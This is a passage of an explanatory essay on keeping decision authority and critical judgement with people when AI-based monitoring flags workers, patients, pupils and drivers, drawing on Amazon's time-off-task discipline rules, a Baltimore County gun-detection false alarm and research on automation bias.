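# Keeping authority and critical judgement with people under AI-based monitoring

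## What AI-based monitoring is and who takes part in it

AI-based monitoring is the use of software to observe people and pick out those people or events that seem to need attention. Employers use it on warehouse staff, office workers and drivers, hospitals use it on patients, and schools use it on pupils. The software produces flags, which are alerts, scores or warnings that someone has slowed down, is falling ill, may be carrying a weapon or is about to nod off. Somebody then has to decide what to do about each flag, and some flags are false, meaning that the reported event did not happen. Two practical problems are whether the people being monitored should have a share in these decisions, and how an organisation can ensure that the people who check flags use their own judgement when they tend to go along with them.

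Most of the law and research on AI-based monitoring concerns workplaces. *Artificial intelligence for worker management* (Christenko, Jankauskaitė and colleagues, 2022), an overview for the EU's workplace safety agency, describes systems that gather data on workers, often in real time, and feed it into a model. The model either makes decisions more or less automatically or informs the people who make them. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, covers any digital tool that employers use to track workers or make decisions about them, and points out that many such tools run on simple rules and contain no AI. Christenko and colleagues note that some organisations do not know whether the tools they rent use AI. Whether a tool uses AI has limited bearing on who decides, because a fixed rule and a neural network both produce a flag that somebody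 must accept or reject, although the rule is easier to explain and dispute.

Nobody knows precisely how common workplace monitoring is. The UK government cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity. It also cites 2023 research by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, which found that one in five employers monitored staff. This suggests growth, but the figures come from separate surveys. The government also warns that estimates since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%, probably because researchers define monitoring differently and cover different technologies and sectors. Monitoring seems to be more common in larger organisations. In the somewhat older European survey data that Christenko and colleagues report, about 6% of organisations with five to nine employees used systems to monitor performance, compared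 with 19% of those with 250 or more.

### From a record to an action

Monitoring systems use very different technologies but follow a similar sequence. A sensor or log records something, a model or rule draws an inference from it, a threshold turns the inference into a flag, a person decides or fails to decide what to do, an action follows, and a record remains. Different people hold power at different steps.

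Amazon's system for "time off task" (TOT) is a good worked example because its internal instructions are public and, as the system is rule-based, every step is visible. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), which the legal campaign group Foxglove published, set out what managers at its Staten Island warehouse had to do. The guidelines date from 2019, according to Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022).

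The record comes from the handheld scanner that a worker uses to log each item. Whoever chooses the sensor controls this step. That is usually the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is accountable for it, which chooses among a vendor's products. Amazon is both deployer and vendor. A representative (a union, works council or elected person who speaks for the workers as a group) can influence the choice only if the workers have one and the deployer consults it before buying. The monitored person can change the record only by behaving differently.

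The next step is inference, in which the software counts any gap of five minutes or more between scans as time off task. Much of the error enters here, because a jammed workstation, a trip to the toilet and idleness all look the same in the scanner's log. Whoever wrote the rule or trained the model controls this step, and a deployer that rents the software may have little idea how it works.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many people come up for discipline before any manager has looked at their cases. At Staten Island, 30 to 59 minutes in a day meant a first written warning, 60 to 119 minutes a final one, and two hours dismissal. For working speed, Amazon compared workers with each other. In *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, a sworn statement, Stephens (2020), an Amazon human resources director, explained that the slowest 5% of workers became eligible for discipline if they met certain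 other criteria. Because this threshold is relative, some workers always fall in the slowest 5%, however hard everybody works.

The reviewer is the person who looks at a flag, before or after the organisation acts on it, and makes a decision. Under the Staten Island guidelines, each manager was to find the "top offender" of the shift, ask that worker to account for the gaps, and deduct any time for which there was a "true barrier". In a sample case that Vice describes, the manager excused a bathroom visit and an equipment fault but not a trip to the wrong floor, a chat with a colleague or eleven minutes that the worker could not remember. Small differences in what a manager excuses can decide the outcome. The US Senate HELP Committee, whose staff investigated Amazon's warehouses, found a record of a worker who attributed 48 idle minutes to several restroom trips. The manager excused 14 of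 them, and the worker received a written warning for the remaining 34. Excusing five more would have brought the total below 30 minutes, the point at which Amazon starts counting idle time.

Human resources staff approved the wording of the warning, and the manager delivered it by the end of the worker's next shift. Warnings stayed on file and counted for twelve months. A worker with a clean record lost their job at two hours off task, while one already on a final warning lost it at 30 minutes. So a false flag that the reviewer misses increases the risk that the worker will be dismissed over the next flag, whether that one is true or false. Hourly staff with at least 90 days of service could appeal certain disciplinary actions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, but temporary agency staff could not.

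The reviewer may be someone in another country who does not know the worker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) describes cameras over the stations where workers place goods on shelves. When the software could not tell what had happened, the clip went to reviewers in India and Costa Rica, who checked up to 8,000 a day. Amazon also timed the reviewers. In one ranking of 25, the fastest averaged 5.7 seconds a clip and the slowest 13. Their main job was to locate stock, though two former employees said that reviewers could also report breaches of the stowing rules. Amazon replied that it used the cameras only for inventory and disputed some of the other allegations. One of the nine warehouse workers the Bureau asked knew that footage could go abroad for checking.

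### A hospital, a school and a vehicle

In a hospital, software may estimate a patient's chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from the pulse, temperature and laboratory results in the electronic record, and alert a nurse or doctor when the estimate passes a set level. The clinician then examines the patient and decides whether to start treatment. The patient, who is the person being monitored, is typically not told about the alert, although the patient or a relative at the bedside may know best whether something has changed since the morning.

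Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert to search images from more than 7,000 cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025), the district's safety staff immediately review each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. On 20 October 2025, the software mistakenly flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps, and staff cancelled the alert. But the principal contacted the officer stationed at the school, who called the county police, who handcuffed the student at gunpoint, the newspaper AFRO reported. The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled, according to a summary in Particle News' *Baltimore County leaders call for review after AI gun alert*. The state's inspector general for education later concluded that the student's hand movement, rather than the bag, had triggered the alert,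 and called for more training, The Baltimore Banner reported.

The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that the vendor conceded a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed. That is fair in a narrow sense, because the reviewers had the power to cancel the flag and used it correctly. But some people had evidently heard about the alert and not its cancellation, and a reviewer's decision can't protect anyone unless the people who act on alerts know about it.

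In a vehicle, a camera faces the driver, a model estimates drowsiness from the eyelids and head position, and an alarm sounds past some threshold. No one else can pull over in the next few seconds, so the monitored person must also judge the flag and act on it, possibly while half asleep. If the system also sends a clip to the employer, a manager reviews it, and the driver is only the subject of that review. The UK government uses this technology as an example of why purpose matters, saying that an employer that installs driver-facing cameras should make clear whether it mainly wants safer roads, cheaper insurance or a check on performance. A driver who suspects the purpose is to check performance may well take the alarm as an accusation.

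### Authority, judgement and deference

Decision authority is the recognised power to make, block, change or reverse a decision. Critical judgement is weighing a flag against other evidence while being ready to reject it. A person can easily have one without the other. A manager who may cancel any warning but never looks into one has authority but does not exercise judgement. A driver may know that a fatigue alarm was wrong but lack the authority to stop the employer from counting it.

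Automation bias is the most common reason that people with authority stop exercising judgement. It is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it does not report, despite available evidence to the contrary. Experiments have measured the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong flag, as when a manager signs a warning although the maintenance log shows that the worker's station was broken. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something real because no flag appeared, as when a nurse sees no alert on the screen and passes by a patient who looks grey and confused. Checking every flag carefully guards only against errors of commission. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes an "aversion bias", the habit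 of rejecting a system's suggestions on principle, and warns that such rigid attitudes sometimes cause human intervention to make outcomes worse.

It also matters when the reviewer acts. Some reviewers approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human "in the loop", so nothing happens to the monitored person until the reviewer acts. Others watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong, which is called having a human "on the loop". This second arrangement is sometimes the only workable one, since a fatigue alarm cannot wait for approval. But if the reviewer is ill, overworked or not looking, the system's decisions take effect as if the reviewer had approved them.

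### The Baltimore warehouse

This difference was central to a dispute over an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate* (Lecher, 2019), published in The Verge, describes a 2018 letter from a lawyer for the company to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices. Responding to a dismissed worker, the lawyer wrote that Amazon had dismissed "hundreds" of people at the site for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018. Its system tracked each worker's rate and generated any warnings or terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon put the number dismissed at about 300. Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, a longer extract of the same report, gives the site's full-time staff as about 2,500. If the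 rate was steady, Amazon was dismissing more than a tenth of them a year for productivity alone.

Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process. According to *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, from the Seattle radio station KUOW, the lawyer had similarly explained in the letter that managers could stop a warning if the worker's excuse satisfied them, but that the system automatically ended the employment after several warnings. Amazon then said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, described the lawyer's statements as an error and said that it was correcting the record with the Board.

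Both of these contradictory accounts come from interested parties. A lawyer answering a complaint about a dismissal may have reason to stress automation, because a supervisor can hardly have taken revenge through a dismissal that no supervisor chose. A company answering the press has reason to stress the role of its managers. The sworn account that Stephens gave in 2020, in a lawsuit against Amazon, supports the company. She said that the computer only proposed warnings, which workers did not see, and that managers went through them every week, "frequently" exempted many people, and had to talk to a worker before giving negative feedback. But she was describing general policy, not what happened in Baltimore in 2017 and 2018.

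In the lawyer's account, supervisors watched and could step in, while in Stephens's account they gave approval. Both accounts include a power to override, meaning to decide against the system's output, but neither shows how much supervisors used it. Three hundred dismissals could have occurred whether managers investigated every case or none. Determining which happened would require knowing how many warnings the system generated, and how many of them supervisors stopped and why. The denial that KUOW quotes uses the word "frequently" but gives no such figures. The UK government observes that a process that begins as support for human decisions can function as a solely automated one if the oversight is token, and the two can look identical to an outsider.

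Using the power may also get supervisors into trouble with their own superiors. Low-level managers at other Amazon sites told the Senate HELP Committee that they had to speak to the slowest workers on every shift and were confronted by their superiors if they did not. Whenever output was low, one of them expected to be told that it would have been higher "if you had done your audits".

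## Why the people monitored should keep authority, and the case against

If managers get into trouble for excusing workers, some will stop doing it, and the worker may then be the only person with a reason to challenge a warning. People disagree about whether workers, or monitored people in general, should have any authority to do so. The five main arguments in favour support different rights, ranging from only giving evidence to sharing in writing the rules.

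### What the monitored person knows

A scanner or camera records only some of the facts relevant to a decision, and the monitored person often knows others. Ignoring those facts leads to avoidable mistakes, so the decision-maker should get the person's account before acting on a flag.

The premises are hard to deny for a system like Amazon's, which logs the same gap whether a workstation jams or a worker has a long chat. The argument is weakest where it relies on workers' memory. In Amazon's own sample case, the worker could not account for eleven minutes, and few people could reconstruct a shift five minutes at a time. A manager who asks on the same day will get better evidence than one who asks a month later.

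Missing context also seems to affect how workers behave. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that "decontextualization", the loss of the circumstances around the data, helps determine whether workers comply with surveillance or resist it. Their evidence is a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The survey can connect attitudes with behaviour, but it can't show that hearing workers out would change either.

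Monitored people's explanations should be checked, because they have an interest in excusing themselves. A worker facing dismissal has good reason to say that the station jammed, even if it didn't. A manager can compare many such explanations with records the worker doesn't control, such as the maintenance log. But self-interest isn't a reason to disregard what people say, and courts let defendants testify even though they want to be acquitted. Deployers and vendors have interests too, as the vendor in Baltimore County did when it defended its gun-detection software.

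Some explanations can't be checked against any record. A driver may say they were squinting at the sun, or a worker may say they felt faint. The reviewer then has to choose whether to believe them, and any policy will wrongly excuse some people or wrongly punish some. When someone could lose their job over a flag about half an hour of scanning, wrongly excusing them seems the less serious mistake, though it may not be when the flag is a fatigue alarm in a lorry.

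All this supports letting the people monitored give evidence, but it does not show that they should decide. A witness knows things the judge does not, but that doesn't entitle the witness to give the verdict. Their knowledge is an argument for authority only when it cannot reach anyone else in time, as with the drowsy driver.

### Autonomy and dignity

People can explain their conduct and change it for reasons. Judging them without giving them a say treats them as objects to be managed. If that is wrong, at least where no pressing need requires it, monitored people should have a say in judgements about them. The Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl similarly argues in *Regulating AI at Work* that managerial decisions without human involvement can violate people's dignity, for example in disciplinary matters. But a human manager can also refuse to listen, so adding a human decision-maker does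 not by itself give monitored people a say.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, with nearly 1,200 participants in total, on whether people react worse to surveillance by AI than by a person. In the first, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They remembered less autonomy under AI (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to resist. These recollections are weak evidence because the two occasions may have differed in other ways.

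They then monitored students in a video call. Groups thought up themes for a theme park while being watched, supposedly, by either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, a message told them they were not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for one part of the park. Among the 157 students, 30.9% of the AI-surveillance group criticised the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of the human-surveillance group. The AI group also produced fewer ideas, 6.1 on average against 8.4.

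The research assistant had delivered the message in person, though, while the AI's message came in writing and its feed stayed in the room. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences and repeated the experiment with 117 people. This time 11.7% complained about the AI and nobody complained about the human, and the gap in ideas narrowed to 6.2 under the AI against 7.7 under the human. People's lower sense of autonomy under the AI statistically accounted for the additional complaints but not for the smaller number of ideas, which may have had another cause, such as trouble concentrating.

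Every group got the same rebuke, apparently regardless of what it had produced, and could not contest it. One student objected that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The experiments are good evidence that people mind monitoring by software more than monitoring by people. They are only indirect evidence that a right to reply would help, because the students had no say under either. Zitek recommends letting people add context, according to *Study: More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees* (Dean, 2024). This seems sensible, but the experiments did not test it.

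Schlund and Zitek did test a change of purpose, and it mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did the monitoring. They asked 814 people to imagine selling by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Some read that an algorithm or a person would evaluate their performance, and others that it would give them feedback to help them develop. Under evaluation, people felt less autonomy with the algorithm (2.49) than with a person (2.85). When the purpose was to help them develop, the figures were 3.18 and 3.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the algorithm, intention to quit was 5.20 under evaluation and 4.34 when the purpose was development.

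Telling participants that the algorithm was there to help raised their sense of autonomy by about 0.7 points but gave them no power over anything. A deployer could put the same sentence in a staff handbook and still use the data to discipline people, although Schlund and Zitek warn that this could lead to an extensive backlash. An honest deployer would keep coaching data out of disciplinary decisions altogether, which means giving up one use of the data.

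An earlier study, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), reports five experiments in which people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about negative judgement. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that tracking is easier to accept when people experience it as information rather than control. These results can be reconciled with the later ones if people mainly dislike adverse judgements that they can't influence. When tracking only gives people feedback, nobody is judging them until a human observer is added. For drivers, this would favour a fatigue alarm that sounds in the cab and sends nothing to the office.

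### A hearing before the decision

The argument from fair procedure rests more directly on the deployer's own interests. People accept adverse decisions more readily if somebody has listened to them first, a familiar idea in the psychology of procedural justice. Organisations that monitor people make many adverse decisions and need people to accept them, so they have a reason to listen even if they don't care about dignity.

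Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people rights over some solely automated decisions. They can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result (Adams-Prassl, 2025, *Should we ban automated decisions?*).

But the benefit depends on how the process feels to workers. A manager who pretends to consider a worker's explanation and then issues the warning anyway may get the same acceptance with less effort, at least until workers notice. This is why some object that participation can make a bad system seem legitimate. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites earlier critics of participatory AI who warned that participation may do no more than this when it fails to redistribute authority.

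The best reply is to ensure that the hearing can change the outcome, and to let workers see how often it does. If workers stay away, the system will usually run anyway, without input from the people who know its faults. But if a system should not exist, helping to choose its settings is a poor use of influence. In most circumstances, for example, EU law bans software that infers employees' emotions. A representative who takes part needs to be free to conclude that a system should not be used, and to say so publicly.

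### Who sets the metric

Metrics and thresholds determine who is considered for discipline, so whoever sets them has power over the people monitored. That power needs either those people's agreement or an outside check. But agreement counts for little from someone who depends on the job. Monitored people therefore need a share in setting the terms of monitoring, or at least some protection that does not require their consent.

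Ji describes how much is decided at this stage, when need is turned into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. None of these decisions is visible in an individual case. An Amazon worker could persuade a manager to excuse some idle minutes but had no influence on the 30-minute limit. When a threshold is relative, excusing one worker may even push another into the slowest 5%.

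European guidelines that Adams-Prassl quotes accept that employees are almost never free to give or refuse consent, and Adams-Prassl would bar employers from relying on consent for algorithmic management. Managers also learn more and more about workers, while workers know little about what data employers collect or how they use it. This imbalance helps managers in negotiations over pay and conditions. According to *Negotiating the future of work*, by the think tank IPPR, UK law gives workers little scope to influence whether employers adopt surveillance technology. This is one reason unions prefer to bargain over it collectively.

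An employer can answer that it pays for the warehouse, is responsible for late parcels and has to set some standard. That is true, but the argument is only against the employer having sole say. A stronger objection is that the check on its power need not come from the workers. Legislatures and courts can limit that power without consulting them, as the ban on emotion recognition shows. The case for giving authority to workers in particular therefore depends on the argument about knowledge, because they find out early where a metric goes wrong.

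Adams-Prassl reports that BT, the British telecommunications company, designed its software for assigning repair jobs with input from the engineers whose work the software would organise. BT got the savings it wanted, and the engineers kept some influence over their schedules. This is encouraging, but both sides gain when the right engineer goes to the right job. They have less common ground on a threshold for dismissal, so success with scheduling doesn't show that the same approach would work there.

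### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. Blaming people for what they could not control is unfair, and it lets designers and managers escape responsibility. So anyone who will be blamed should have real authority.

The argument draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged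 that managers had ignored recurring faults and cut corners on testing.

Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is especially relevant to alert designers. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to supervising it. They put the plane into a stall. When the nose was at its highest, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control.

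However, these cases weaken the argument's conclusion. US regulations make the pilot the "final authority" over the aircraft, and courts have consistently used that authority to assign liability. Formal authority seems to attract blame rather than prevent it. The operators Elish describes lacked accurate information, time and recent practice, and a job description that gives someone authority without these only makes that person easier to blame.

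The operator does not always take the blame, however. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed in commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months looking into the cause before the accidents became public. The technicians also had no way to know that the machine had malfunctioned unless a patient felt pain.

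In monitoring, the person in the position Elish describes is usually the reviewer. A manager who signs a stack of computer-generated warnings every week could easily become a crumple zone, so the argument supports real authority for that manager rather than for the worker. The driver is an exception because the driver is both the operator and the person monitored. If a driver carries on after a fatigue alarm and crashes, the log will show a warning and a decision to ignore it, but not that the driver would have lost a bonus or the job by stopping. For drivers, the argument specifically supports the authority to stop without a penalty.

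### Whom oversight protects

Most research on human oversight also focuses on the operator, examining whether a judge, doctor or recruiter still exercises sound judgement when a computer advises them. Ji objects that this puts the wrong person at the centre. The person affected by the decision also needs room to understand, question and reshape it, and a careful reviewer does not automatically provide that. Ji finds research on recourse, or ways to get an unfavourable decision reversed, more promising. But recourse usually starts after somebody else has set the target.

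Ji writes about "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for making a momentous and often irreversible decision while remaining aware of the life one gives up. The illusion of opting arises when people still appear to have such a choice but AI has weakened their ability to make it, as might happen to a student choosing a career. Warehouse monitoring is a rather different case, because a worker who gets a warning for slow scanning isn't choosing a way of life.

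The point about fixed targets still applies. A Staten Island worker could dispute every idle minute, and a conscientious manager could weigh each one, but neither could change how Amazon measures work. However, protecting the reviewer's judgement need not conflict with protecting the authority of the people monitored. The staff who cancelled the gun alert in Baltimore County were reviewers using sound judgement, and nothing could have served the student better at that moment. Protecting the reviewer's judgement fails the monitored person mainly when the reviewer faithfully applies a bad criterion.

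### When waiting is dangerous

One objection is that some flags concern danger to other people and need an immediate response. If a camera picks out what may be a gun, or a lorry driver's eyes are closing, nobody should wait to hear the monitored person's side. This urgency justifies acting without a hearing in the first few minutes, but it is no reason to refuse one afterwards, before a suspension becomes a dismissal or the alert goes on a permanent record.

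Some of the harm happens in those first few minutes, and no later hearing could undo what happened to the student in Baltimore County. But the human check there was quick enough, so the need for speed does not by itself rule out human review.

In a case on automated analysis of traffic and location data, which Adams-Prassl excerpts, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that such analysis always involves some error. Someone must therefore re-examine each positive result by non-automated means before the authorities take a measure against the person. One such measure was further surveillance in real time, which can generally wait for this review, but a fatigue alarm can't.

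When a drowsiness alarm sounds, leaving the decision entirely to the driver also means relying on judgement that drowsiness may have impaired. An employer might reasonably let drivers dispute what goes on their record without letting them switch the alarm off.

### When overrides lower accuracy

The most serious objection may be that people often make worse decisions than the systems they overrule. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which predates modern AI, pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experts with more experience did no better against the formulas. The experts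 also did relatively worse when they had interview data, which raises doubts about having reviewers talk to the people they are judging.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses 370 results from 106 experiments to examine whether a person and a system do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

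When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same experimental design produced both outcomes. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

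The pattern is the same with newer generative systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on these systems. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the AI alone.

In medicine, AI increasingly outperforms people. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis, including on real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as physicians on complex cases, but those physicians were generalists.

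Specialists do not always benefit from good advice either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it with AI assistance in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials, including one from 2026, in which doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

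Some people now want to remove doctors from the process. In September 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the American Medical Association's journal that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive medical work than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that some of the studies they cited were simulations and that some contradicted their argument, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

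This counts less against giving monitored people authority than it seems to, because the experiments mostly concern a different kind of intervention. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's output and then made the final choice. In the hotel and bird tasks, that person had no private information about the item. A worker who reports a jammed station, however, adds a fact that the system did not have. Grove and colleagues' finding about interviews suggests checking that fact, correcting the record and applying the rule again, instead of letting a conversation leave a general impression. Amazon's managers did roughly this when they subtracted excused minutes from the total.

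Results from diagnosis also do not show whether human reviewers or an AI system are better at judging idleness or recognising a gun. A deployer has to measure that for its own system and reviewers. If the reviewers are better, the 2024 analysis suggests that their overrides will probably help.

### If the system is usually right

Suppose that 95% of a system's flags are true and that reviewers who cancel one are usually mistaken. The argument from knowledge is then somewhat weaker, because there are fewer false flags to expose. But 10,000 flags would still include 500 false ones, and the people concerned may be the only ones who can identify them. A true flag can also be misleading. The scanner's log may correctly show that a worker stopped for 48 minutes, but the worker may have spent that time looking after an injured colleague.

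The argument from power hardly weakens as monitoring becomes more accurate, because accuracy is always relative to a standard. A sepsis alert is right if the patient has sepsis, which both the patient and the hospital want to know. There is no comparable fact about how many idle minutes deserve a warning. Amazon chose 30, and a perfectly accurate system would apply that threshold more consistently, giving a worker who thinks it unreasonable more to complain about.

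A model can also perform well on average but poorly on difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model whose advice was good overall but weaker when cases were complex. In an experiment with 228 physicians, whose decisions a panel of sepsis experts had scored in advance, the physicians often performed sub-optimally on complex cases too, so the model's weakness doesn't by itself show that people should handle those cases.

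If human overrides do more harm than good, monitored people may gain little from a right to have a person decide. Adams-Prassl doubts that this right should cover every decision and notes that human intervention can be counterproductive. People could instead help shape the system beforehand, challenge individual decisions afterwards and take part in regular reviews of its overall effects. Adams-Prassl would still allow outright bans on automating particular decisions, such as ending someone's employment. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for dividing the work this way. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments.

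Even with years of data, it can be hard to tell whether overrides are helping. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. When they diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot in the meantime. The fall in rejections is also ambiguous, since radiologists would reject fewer flags whether they had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it.

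## How automation bias weakens human review

The radiologists' falling rejection rate is hard to interpret because nobody knew for certain which of the software's flags were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by deliberately giving people wrong advice, keeping the evidence against it available, and counting how often people follow the advice anyway.

### The flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment of this kind in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were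 always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Almost a quarter of the group followed all six, and one student followed none.

Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at these totals would keep the aid and might never notice that its staff now missed things they used to catch.

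The students knew the aid could be wrong. They estimated that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to prevent automation bias, although students with ten minutes' practice and nothing at stake may be a poor guide to how professionals behave.

### Attention moves to other tasks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and proposed a model built around attention. Complacency, or checking a system too little, arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Checking a system that is usually right rarely turns up an error, so people learn to check it less. Missed events often leave no trace, so people may not find out that they have started missing them.

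Nurses who use sepsis software often have good reason to pay less attention to patients it hasn't flagged. A nurse with eight patients would gain nothing from the software by examining them all as if the hospital didn't have it. But a patient whose sepsis the software misses may then get less attention than before the hospital bought it.

The simulator results only partly fit this account. Students with the aid missed more on the gauges and map when it gave no prompt, but any attention they saved did not measurably improve their main task, steering. They also found the work just as difficult as students without it did.

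### The flag colours the evidence

People also follow wrong advice about something they are looking straight at, which divided attention doesn't easily explain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

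The set-up probably exaggerates the effect. Radiologists in a hospital would soon stop trusting software that got nearly a third of its cases wrong, and they would know that a patient depended on the answer. Even so, the image in front of the participants contained the evidence against each wrong suggestion.

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of an initial figure on later judgement. A reviewer who starts from a conclusion also tends to look for evidence that fits it and to read ambiguous evidence as support. A manager who has just read that a worker was idle for 48 minutes may dismiss the worker's report of a jammed workstation as an excuse. If the worker had reported the jam first, the same manager might have accepted it and discounted the gap in the log.

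A flag can also change what the reviewer thinks the decision is about. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Algorithmic risk assessments led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. This can happen even when the score is accurate. A manager looking at an idle-time figure may forget that the worker makes fewer packing mistakes than anyone else on the shift.

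Explaining the flag does not reliably reduce automation bias. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. That may be because an explanation usually points to the evidence behind the flag, so a reviewer who needs to reject the flag still has to find the evidence against it.

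### Disagreement costs effort

Reviewers may be able to accept a flag with one click but often have to fill in a form to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers to test how this difference affects reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, cites the experiment as an example of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias.

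Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each below a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand, and they scored each participant on the last seven, four of which were wrong. To reject a figure, some participants only had to mark it incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

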